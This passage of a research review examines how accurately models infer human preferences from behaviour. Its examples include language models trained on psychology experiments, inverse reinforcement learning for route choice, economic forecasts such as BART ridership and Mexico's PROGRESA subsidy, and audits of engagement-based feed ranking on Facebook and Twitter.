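Model size hardly affected how well the models predicted new people's choices in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur when training could adjust enough of the smaller model. Log loss ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537 across the eight models they compared most closely. Training on human choices lowered log loss by an average of 0.188, about ten times as much as moving from the smallest of these models to the largest.

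Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments from outside the collection, where the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 and the largest model in each family did best. Training on Psych-101 also helped less on these experiments. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter model without that training, although all fourteen had beaten it on familiar experiments. A model that predicts familiar choices accurately may therefore predict poorly in new kinds of situations, where an assistant would most need help.

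Oh and Gobet then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived, so that 1 means the model lost nothing and 0 means it did no better than guessing:

| Information left in the transcript | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders for what people saw and the results of their choices | −0.12 |
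| Only people's earlier choices | −0.26 |

The last two rows also include a minimal description of the possible responses. Removing the instructions worsened the models' predictions only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing the content of the task made them worse than guessing. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two strongly sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average.

In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier rounds. This barely changed the models' predictions in a task with independent rounds, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. The models therefore seem to use order when it matters, which a crude shortcut would not explain.

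Oh and Gobet still do not call their models theories of cognition. The models include no proposed mechanism, so they can't explain how a person arrives at a choice. The removal tests show which information the models depend on, but concluding that people depended on it too requires a further inference.

### Testing the tests

Removing or replacing part of a model's input is called *ablation*. If a model's predictions barely change when researchers remove the rewards, they may conclude that people paid little attention to rewards. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (Xie, September 2026) tested this inference on simulated people whose real dependence on rewards Xie had set.

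In one task, each simulated person made 200 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. After each choice, the person moved their estimate of that option's value part of the way towards the reward they received. Xie varied how much the next choice depended on these estimates and how much it depended on a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. At one extreme, only the estimates mattered, apart from some random choices.

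A model could predict people's choices well without seeing their rewards. Xie trained one version of Llama on choices and rewards and another on choices alone. The first had a log loss of 0.39 and the second 0.48, while guessing would score 1.39. The second model could do this because choices give some information about rewards. Somebody who has picked the third option six times in a row has probably been doing well with it and will probably pick it again.

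Xie then tested the models trained with rewards on each person's real choices paired with someone else's rewards. He did the same with the process that had generated the choices. That process's log loss rose by 2.07, because its predictions depended entirely on the rewards, while Llama's rose by only 0.19. A researcher relying on Llama alone might have wrongly concluded that these people cared little about rewards.

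The next table compares accuracy with the error in each model's reaction, meaning how far the change in its probabilities was from the change in the true process. Lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Log loss with the real rewards | Error in reaction to swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with further training | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Small recurrent network | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Small transformer | 0.46 | 0.59 |
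| Simple learning rule | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The simple rule predicted worst but reacted most like the simulated people. It had an advantage because it updates its estimates the same way they do. In a second task, where people searched a grid for high rewards, Llama did better than the simple rule on both measures. Better prediction therefore doesn't always come with a more faithful reaction, so researchers have to test for each separately.

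Xie trained Llama only once for each setting, and the simulated people were much simpler than real ones. His result means that Oh and Gobet would need other evidence to conclude that the people in the experiments used the same information as their models. It doesn't show that they are wrong about which information the models use.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes a study by Vafa and colleagues of models trained on simulated orbits. The models predicted orbits very accurately but failed at related physics tasks. They did not seem to have learned Newton's laws, which had generated every orbit in the training data.

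A model can predict a planet's orbit without using the law of gravity, because the planet repeats the same path. Serre and Pavlick compare this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well from a false account of why they move. Predicting the orbit under changed conditions requires the law of gravity. If the sun had four times its mass, a planet circling at the same distance would take half as long to go round, which can't be worked out from a record of the old orbit alone.

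The orbit study shows that a model can predict well without having found the process behind its data. It does not show that models of human choice have failed in the same way. But researchers could detect the failure in the orbit study because they knew Newton's laws, and they have nothing comparable for human motives.

Accurate predictions alone don't reveal those motives. Applying the log-probability estimate from the two-room example to Centaur's predictions would produce a reward function that was just as accurate in all 160 experiments, but it would add no information about what the participants wanted.

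### Credit for explaining a choice

Language models can also give reasons for the choices they predict, but those reasons may not explain the choices. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a model that learned to write out its reasoning before predicting choices from choices13k. Some of the reasons it gave, such as loss aversion and attention to small probabilities, are plausible. It also gave delay discounting and social norms as reasons, although the gambles don't involve other people or choosing between earlier and later payments.

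Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that such models deserve credit for predicting choices and producing plausible reasons, but not yet for explaining the choices. A model could predict that somebody will refuse a gamble and then attach a textbook reason that would sound right whether or not it had anything to do with the person. Even if the model did use its written reasoning to make the prediction, the person might have chosen for a different reason.

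Wang asks researchers to say exactly what an explanation is about, then look for evidence that a method that only produces plausible stories could not match. To test the claim that people refused gambles because they dislike losses, researchers could present the same payoffs as gains from a lower starting point and check whether choices change as the explanation implies. They could also try the method on simulated people whose motives they know, as Xie did.

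Wang thinks the strongest opposing view is that a model explains a choice if it predicts it accurately and gives a psychologically plausible reason for it. People's own accounts of their choices are often incomplete or made up afterwards, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a machine. Wang answers that psychologists don't take people's accounts on trust either. In one well-known experiment, the experimenters secretly swapped the outcomes of people's choices, and participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

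*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) suggests that the exact mechanism behind a decision may matter less to engineers than accurate predictions that carry over to other contexts. Such predictions are enough for a self-driving car that has to anticipate whether a pedestrian will step into the road, but not for an assistant that places bets for the person who refused the $15 gamble. Both explanations of that refusal predict the same choice, but the assistant needs to know whether the person dislikes losing money or overestimates the chance of losing it.

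### Where a theory falls short

A strong predictor helps theorists tell a bad theory from unpredictable behaviour. Suppose that people choose the first of two options 70% of the time, and nothing measurable helps predict who will choose it. The best possible log loss is then 0.61. A theory that scores 0.62 has little room to improve, even though it might look poor compared with the 0.69 that guessing scores.

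Nobody knows the best possible score for predicting real choices, so researchers estimate it with a strong predictor and call the estimate a *noise ceiling*. Suppose lower scores are better, and a theory scores 0.66 where a network scores 0.62 on new data from the same experiment. The theory has then missed a pattern that could improve its score by at least 0.04. The best possible score may be lower than 0.62, because a later network could predict the choices better.

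Looking at individual choices can show what the theory has missed. Binz and colleagues did this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a hypothesis about how people were deciding. The hypothesis was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this rule into a formal model and scored it with a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

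Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and it is easy to see how it works. Since they designed it after seeing where the old rule had failed, a test on new participants would be stronger.

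The method is called scientific regret minimisation, where "regret" means the gap between a theory's predictions and those of a better model, not lost reward. It used to require a large dataset for each experiment. Oh and Gobet describe an earlier project that trained networks on 82.8 million moves in a board game and found systematic failures in a model of how people plan. Centaur made the method possible for an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Oh and Gobet caution that the ceilings from their own models can be trusted only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

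Researchers can also make the search for a theory part of building the network. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* compares structures based on existing theories and uses networks to learn the details from data. The resulting model of learning predicts well, and people can interpret it.

Once two theories both predict choices as accurately as possible, more choices of the same kind will not reveal which is right, but asking people why they chose may help. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) used language models to sort people's written reasons for choosing between gambles. The choices implied by those reasons matched the actual ones 95% of the time. The written reasons also gave a simpler account of how people decided than reasons inferred from the choices alone, and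 depended more on the problem than on the person.

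## Field data: objectives estimated from travel and household decisions

In laboratory studies, researchers set the options and usually the goal. Economists have long estimated objectives from decisions that people had to make anyway, such as how to get to work or whether to keep a child in school. These decisions have real consequences, and people have often had years to learn about them. But researchers didn't assign the goal, so they can't compare the inferred reward with the true one. The most demanding test available is to forecast how people will respond to a change and then compare the forecast with what they do.

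### One formula, two readings

The economist Daniel McFadden started thinking about choices between separate options, such as car or bus, in the mid-1960s. In ACCESS Magazine, he recalls reasoning that people's tastes differ, so self-interest leads them to choose different options. A change in fares causes people who were nearly indifferent between the options to switch. An observer who can't see individual tastes can still predict what share of people will choose each option.

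Economists later applied the same idea to repeated decisions by one person. They assume the person values option a at Q(a) + ε(a), where Q(a) is the part the observer can model and ε(a) is everything else the person knows or feels about the option at that moment. The person always takes the option with the highest total. If the ε terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right-hand tail, the choice probabilities follow the softmax formula exactly. A higher β in that formula means ε varies less.

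IRL researchers often treat this randomness as mistakes instead, as Ramachandran and Amir do according to Rawat and Rust.

Suppose a commuter's train is worth 1 on average and the bus 0, and β is 2. The commuter takes the train on 88% of mornings. An assistant could book the train every day, or it could tell the commuter about a second bus that is no better on average than the first:

| | Hidden reasons | Mistakes |
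|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the train | 88% | 88% |
| Average value when the commuter chooses | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| Average value if the assistant always books the train | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of taking the train with a second bus | 79% | 79% |
| Average value with a second bus | 1.12 | 0.79 |

If the commuter takes the bus for hidden reasons, such as an errand on the way, they are slightly worse off when the assistant books the train every day, and they benefit from a second bus because it will sometimes suit them better. If they take the bus by mistake, the assistant should book the train every day and not mention the second bus.

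The models make the same prediction for a single choice, but their predictions can differ slightly over a series. In the hidden-reasons model, a commuter expects tomorrow's choice to be worth 1.06, because they will be free to take the bus when it suits them. In Ramachandran and Amir's version, tomorrow's choice is worth 1, as if the commuter will make no more mistakes. Maximum causal entropy, which adds a bonus for varied choices, makes the same predictions as the hidden-reasons model at every step, so no record of choices can distinguish the two. Rawat and Rust doubt that people value variety in their choices for its own sake.

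In a third derivation, by Matějka and McKay, learning about the options takes effort, and people stop when more information isn't worth it. The assistant would then have a different job again, such as showing the commuter live departure times.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Harold Zurcher was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) used about ten years of Zurcher's records to infer the costs he was trying to keep down. Earlier research on maintenance had started from known costs and worked out the best time to replace a machine. Rust called his task the "inverse" problem, 13 years before Ng and Russell published the first IRL algorithms.

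In the model, Zurcher decides each month whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it. If he keeps it, he pays running costs that rise with mileage. If he replaces it, he pays for an overhaul and the mileage goes back to zero. Rust estimated the model from monthly odometer readings and engine replacements for 104 buses.

The 33 engine replacements on one 1975 model took place between 121,300 and 387,300 miles. If mileage were all that mattered, Zurcher would replace every engine of a given type at the same point. Rust attributed such variation to things that Zurcher could see but the data did not include. For example, when a part fails on a high-mileage engine, others may soon follow, so it can make sense to replace the whole engine.

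If scheduling software that has learned from these records treats the variation as error, it should overrule Zurcher when he replaces an engine at 121,300 miles, but it should let him go ahead if it treats the variation as due to factors missing from its data. Rust's case for trusting Zurcher was that he had more than 20 years' experience and good reason to want to keep his job. These are sensible grounds for letting him go ahead, but they come from what Rust knew about Zurcher, not from the mileage at which he replaced engines.

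On average, Zurcher replaced the engines in a newer model of bus 57,600 miles sooner than those in the 1975 buses, even though an overhaul cost about $9,500 for the newer buses and $7,500 for the 1975 ones. Rust concluded that the newer buses' running costs must rise faster. These costs included repairs, fuel and the goodwill that Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down with passengers aboard. Rust had no separate data on maintenance costs or breakdowns, so he could estimate only the total. The newer engines may have worn out faster, or Zurcher may have minded breakdowns more on the company's busiest routes. A manager would look for better parts in the first case and might keep a spare bus ready in the second.

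The model also left out one of Zurcher's options. The company moved older buses to charter work and quiet routes, which put off the need for a new engine. Rust acknowledged that a model with only two choices, keep or replace, was therefore not strictly correct. He used it because a joint model of routes and repairs would have been much more complicated and hard to estimate from so few buses.

### Learning routes from drivers

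Road travel suits IRL because a map defines the states and actions, and GPS records the choices. In the 2008 taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues represented Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 road segments and described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They expressed the estimated penalties in seconds. Each extra road segment, for instance, carried a penalty of 1.4 seconds, which counted against routes made up of many short streets.

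The study's predicted routes overlapped with the actual routes by 79%. Rawat and Rust describe this figure as the share of paths predicted correctly, but predicting a whole path is much harder. The prediction matched at least 90% of the route on only 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route rule. A taxi driver may also be following a passenger's instructions, which the 22 quantities don't cover.

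Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to roads worldwide in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They trained a reward model with 360 million parameters on 110 million trips and report that it improved route quality by 16–24%.

"Quality" here means agreement with what drivers did. Barnes and colleagues counted how often the model's top-ranked route exactly matched the route the person took, using trips kept out of training. They compared this with a rule that picks the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for undesirable features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The table gives the worldwide results for driving. Overlap is the number of road segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

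| Method | Exact matches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The 16% is a relative increase, from 42.8% to 49.6%, or just under seven percentage points. Overlap improved by only three points. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine metropolitan areas, where exact matches rose from about 45% to 56%. These figures don't measure whether journeys became quicker or whether travellers liked the routes more.

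The trips came from people who were navigating with Google Maps. Some of them probably took a route because the app suggested it, so matching their routes is weaker evidence of their own preferences than matching routes that drivers chose unaided.

Much of the improvement came from giving every link in the road network its own reward value. In tests on car trips in the nine areas, a simple model based on road features matched 45.5% of trips exactly. A model with a separate value for each link matched 49.3%, and adding a neural network raised this to 50.3%. The choice of algorithm mattered much less, since Ziebart and colleagues' method reached 50.1% with the same full reward model.

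The reward a model learns for one particular road can reflect things other than travellers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large bonus for the gated stretch, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. This produced the right route, but the bonus offset a map error and did not show that drivers liked the gate. Correcting the map without changing the reward would make the road look better than it is. Barnes and colleagues accept that their model inevitably learns some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

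Because the learned reward applies to any destination, Google can calculate and store each link's reward once, then use an ordinary search to find the best route for each new request. But this test of new journeys used the same road network and the same two weeks.

### A railway that did not exist yet

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART). McFadden wanted to forecast how many people would use it before anyone had been able to choose it. The standard method, the gravity model, divided a city into zones and predicted the traffic between them from their size and the travel time. McFadden thought this was too coarse to predict the effect of a new kind of transport.

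He instead described every way of travelling by features such as cost, waiting time and distance to the nearest stop. Researchers could use people's existing choices to estimate how much each feature mattered, then calculate the value of a train with given fares and times. The softmax formula turns that value into a share of trips. His team surveyed travellers before the railway opened and interviewed the same people again in 1975, once it was running.

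The team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast in 1973, loosely based on gravity models, was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

Ridership forecasts for new railways are often badly wrong. A 1989 study by Don Pickrell, described in Transfers Magazine (2019), examined all ten federally funded urban rail projects then operating in the United States and found that forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%. McFadden's success is therefore impressive, but he says his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of car and bus access to stations. They also overestimated how many people would keep using buses after BART opened.

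The formula may have contributed to the error about buses. In its plain form, it predicts that a new option will take the same proportion of a person's trips from each existing option, so a railway that replaces a tenth of someone's car trips also replaces a tenth of their bus trips. In reality, a train would probably replace a larger proportion of bus trips than of car trips.

The 6.3% was a single total, in which errors in the parts can cancel. A planner who used the same model to decide whether to build station car parks could have made a poor decision, even though the ridership forecast was almost perfect.

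### A subsidy that the families in the data never received

In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The government randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the programme or serve as a comparison. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to families who were not receiving the subsidy and used it to predict the behaviour of those who were. They published the study in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

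In the model, a couple decides each year whether to try for another child and whether each child will go to school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work for pay. The couple cares about household spending, the number of children, their schooling and their time at home. The distance to the nearest secondary school also affects the decision.

A family that keeps a child in school gives up the wage the child could have earned. Todd and Wolpin had no data on families facing different prices for school, but this wage varied with the child's age and the distance to the nearest city. Families' responses to these differences showed how strongly money affected their choices. The model treats a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's earnings, so it can predict the effect of a subsidy that nobody in the data received.

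Todd and Wolpin's 2003 paper covers landless households. For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, predicted and actual attendance differed by less than one percentage point, at around 75% for girls and 77% for boys. Attendance was already fairly high without the subsidy, so the predicted change is a better test than the predicted level. For girls, the model predicted a rise of 10.1 points, starting from those villages' situation in 1997. The experiment showed a rise of 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the calculation.

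The model was less accurate for boys. It predicted a rise about as large as for girls, but the measured effect was smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. For boys and girls who had finished primary school and were behind for their age, it overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points.

The predictions were also less accurate for narrower age groups. At 14 and 15, predicted attendance was 6 points too low for girls and 4 points too high for boys. These groups contained only 78 girls and 121 boys, so chance could explain errors of this size. By the same reasoning, luck partly explains why the predictions for the wider groups were within one point of actual attendance.

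The model also overestimated the average wage of working girls by 28% and of working boys by 10%. Wages allowed Todd and Wolpin to estimate the response to money, yet the forecast was more accurate for girls, whose wages the model overestimated more. As with BART, the forecast was accurate despite a substantial error in one of its components.

Models of people's motives have succeeded in some other forecasts but not all. Todd and Wolpin recount a 1992 study of a firm that offered older workers a bonus to retire. A model in which workers planned ahead predicted their response better than a purely statistical model did. In Keane and Wolpin's 1997 study of careers, the model of motives gave better forecasts for white-collar jobs but worse ones for blue-collar jobs.

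### What an accurate forecast leaves open

The BART and PROGRESA forecasts are stronger evidence for the models than a good fit to past choices, because they were compared with what people did in a situation the data did not contain. They support using the models to predict responses to similar changes, but they are much weaker evidence that the inferred reward measures how well off people are.

Several rewards can give the same forecast. A school subsidy adds a known amount to the payoff for one option, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues proved that rewards which fit the same behaviour also give the same predictions for changes of this kind. A researcher could therefore have forecast the subsidy's effect correctly even with a wrong assumption about the value of staying at home.

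Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, compare their model of a school subsidy programme with one by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago. In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents weigh the interests of the whole household. In the other, each child's schooling serves that child's own interests, independently of parents and siblings. Both models predict a large benefit from moving the subsidy from the early grades, which nearly all children attend anyway, to the later ones. The models therefore give similar predictions of what families will do, even though they make different assumptions about whose preferences explain it. An assistant advising a 14-year-old and her parents would need to know whether they want the same thing.

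Families may also like or dislike taking part in a programme, apart from the money. Todd and Wolpin assumed that they didn't care. Attanasio and colleagues' model allowed for such feelings, but fit the data equally well with or without them. The review also discusses welfare payments that some eligible women don't claim. Economists can interpret this as stigma and estimate its size from the share who don't claim, but only in places that offer the payment. Even there, researchers may have wrongly counted some women as eligible, and would then attribute their not claiming to stigma.

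Misperceptions cause a similar problem. McFadden notes that people respond more to costs they pay on the spot, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as the falling value of their car. A model fitted to this behaviour can correctly forecast that a parking charge will reduce driving more than an equal rise in depreciation. But a researcher who interprets the pattern as a preference will conclude that drivers mind spending a dollar on parking more than losing a dollar to depreciation, when they may simply not have noticed the depreciation.

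The two readings of softmax also matter for deciding how to help the Mexican families. Todd and Wolpin estimated that 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions would increase schooling by only about a fifth as much as the actual subsidy, at a far higher cost. This is a strong argument for attaching conditions if the government's aim is more schooling. Whether conditions are better for the families depends on why they were keeping children out of school. If they had good reasons that the survey missed, an unconditional payment would leave them at least as well off as the same sum tied to attendance. If they were underestimating what school would do for their children, the condition might help them. Because attendance figures can confirm the forecast in either case, they don't show which explanation is right.

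## Online platforms: what people click and what they say they want

Economists who infer a family's objectives from its decisions seldom have a second measure of what the family wanted. Online platforms record far more choices than any household survey, and researchers can also ask users about each one, such as whether they wanted to see the post they just opened. Users' answers often don't match what their clicks suggest.

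In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry keeps milk in stock and sometimes finds new foods the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to limit their snacking by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually switches to large bags, then orders more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The manufacturer gains nothing from this, because it wants a satisfied customer who will buy another pantry.

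The pantry predicts what the owner will eat, but it was meant to stock what the owner wants to eat. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call this an *inversion problem* because the goal depends on a mental state that isn't in the data and has to be inferred from behaviour. They compare it with sonar, where converting an echo's travel time into a distance requires knowing how fast sound travels in water. Inferring what people want from what they do likewise requires knowing how the two are related. That knowledge has to come from psychology, because more records of eating can't supply it. In IRL, it takes the form of the model of the person. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes modern algorithms as sophisticated and accurate, and attributes their failures to the biased decisions they learn from.

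The owner's old shopping habits did contain a clue, because someone who keeps buying small bags may be trying to limit themselves, like the simulated walker who took the long route to avoid the doughnut shop. Once the pantry orders automatically, the owner no longer makes the choices that showed this restraint.

Even a partial inference from behaviour to preferences can help. People click on the top search results partly because of their position. Researchers measured this habit by tracking searchers' eye movements, and engineers used the result to improve search rankings without a full theory of what searchers want.

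### Two Facebook algorithms

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues looked for an inversion problem on Facebook. People tend to favour their own group more when they act quickly, so an algorithm that learns from quick reactions may pick up a bias its users don't want. The researchers compared two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through with little thought, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people report choosing more carefully.

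The researchers had 662 American users share their screens. Interviewers noted the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each friend who had posted, and the users rated how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts with equal ratings, News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups of friends. For friend suggestions, which the researchers recorded for 436 users, they detected no gap and could rule out one larger than 0.19 places.

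They found a similar pattern among 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The gap for friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, though the sample was too small to rule out a gap of 0.8.

One place in 60 is a small difference, but people often read only the first few posts, and their own reactions can increase it. Agan and colleagues also recorded recent likes and comments for 104 of the American users. Friends of the user's own race had written 45% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, about half of the first ten on their feeds, and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to.

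If behaviour is a better guide than ratings, these figures could mean that people want more posts from their own group than they admit. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked guessed it. They add that if people were hiding a bias, this should also have distorted the results for friend suggestions. The second argument is weak because, for friend suggestions, they asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user wanted them as a friend, and people have little reason to misreport familiarity. The different questions also make it harder to compare the two algorithms, which may differ in many ways besides the speed of the decisions they learn from.

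Agan and colleagues isolated the effect of speed in a laboratory experiment. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations, each under a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and sex. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. With less time and a rapid countdown on the screen, the difference was 3.1 points. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 753 white men, the differences were 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 with it, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

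The researchers then trained ranking algorithms on the choices. In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured the user's own group more. In the second experiment, it ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher, compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. An algorithm can turn a slight tendency into a consistent difference in rank because it averages over many choices. But the rushed choices were no more biased than the unhurried ones, so it is odd that they produced the more biased algorithm, and the evidence that haste is to blame is mixed.

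### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined what posts contained rather than who wrote them. They audited Twitter (now X), whose algorithm at the time ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger or otherwise engage.

Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm had selected for each of 806 users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Both lists depend on whom people choose to follow, so comparing them helps to isolate the effect of the ranking. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like each one. The table gives the difference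 between the algorithm's list and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| The reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets: political tweets | −0.18 |

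Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than those in the chronological list, but they wanted its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological list. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

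The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. Over time, the algorithm also influences whom people follow, so the chronological list doesn't reflect only their own decisions.

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the mismatch has persisted. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the researchers asked 715 X users about 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the content of each user's feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, because people engage more with content they disagree with, and even an angry reply counts as interest. But some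 people want to read and answer their opponents, so a post that conflicts with someone's values may still be one they wanted to see.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A company that cared only about its users' welfare could still make this mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a model in which each user has two selves.

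The impulsive self reacts to posts one at a time. Each post has probability p of hooking it, in which case the user goes on to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each post, the reflective self is still interested in more with probability q. A post is worth v on average while this interest lasts and nothing afterwards. Every post also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The reflective self knows how visits usually turn out and decides whether to open the app at all.

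A visit therefore has two parts. The user first reads an average of 1/(1 − q) posts, with a net gain of v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps them there for an average of p/(1 − p) more posts, each of which costs them W. Adding the two parts gives

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, the user stays away. The examples below set W to 1:

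| Content | p | q | v | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.875 | 1.25 | 8 | 2 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the changes lengthen the average visit from five posts to eight. One makes the user better off and the other two make the user worse off, but a platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell which is which. The padded content, such as a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video, does harm even when the impulsive self plays no part.

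If the platform keeps making the original content harder to put down, visits grow to ten posts when p reaches 0.83. At that point the benefit has fallen to zero, and any further increase in p makes the user quit. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. Suppose the value of a post rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The user benefits most when p is about 0.55, with visits of 6.2 posts and a benefit of 6.5. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.90, with visits of 14.5 posts and no benefit to the user.

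Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan suggest using satisfaction surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has. These surveys can mislead a platform that compares long visits with short ones. With the content in the third row, a visit of 8 posts brings an average benefit of 1.7 and a visit of 20 posts brings 5.2, because the reflective self has usually stayed interested for longer during a long visit. The platform might conclude that longer visits are good for people, even though the change that lengthened visits cut the average benefit from 5 to 2. To detect the harm, it would have to compare average satisfaction before and after the change.

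A fall in engagement is just as ambiguous. The Decoder describes an experiment in which people with cleaner feeds spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. They may have enjoyed it less, or they may have left once they had read what they came for. Researchers need a second measure to tell which. Northwestern (2026) describes a test in which researchers surveyed participants every week. A feed that gave less prominence to extreme users reduced people's exposure to toxic content while preserving their enjoyment of the platform.

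### Asking people instead

If clicks mislead, a platform could rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant rated highest out of about twenty. Compared with the algorithm's list, the new one contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, and its tweets made readers happier. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

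On Facebook, ranking by stated preference would have shown people more posts from other racial and religious groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference. They also note that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side if they saw any.

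In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by ranking the less hostile one higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side. But the rule came from the researchers' view of what is good for society, not from what participants said they wanted.

People's stated preferences also depend on the question. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which American adults said that platforms should not amplify hostile content. When Milli's own participants rated particular tweets, the ones they said they wanted included attacks on their opponents. These were different groups of people, but one person could sincerely give both answers, because the first question is about how platforms should work and the second is about what that person likes to read.

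When people say what they want to see, they may describe the reader they would like to be. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose which values their feeds should emphasise. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. This is good evidence that engagement does not track the values people select, but someone who asks for high-minded posts may still find them dull.

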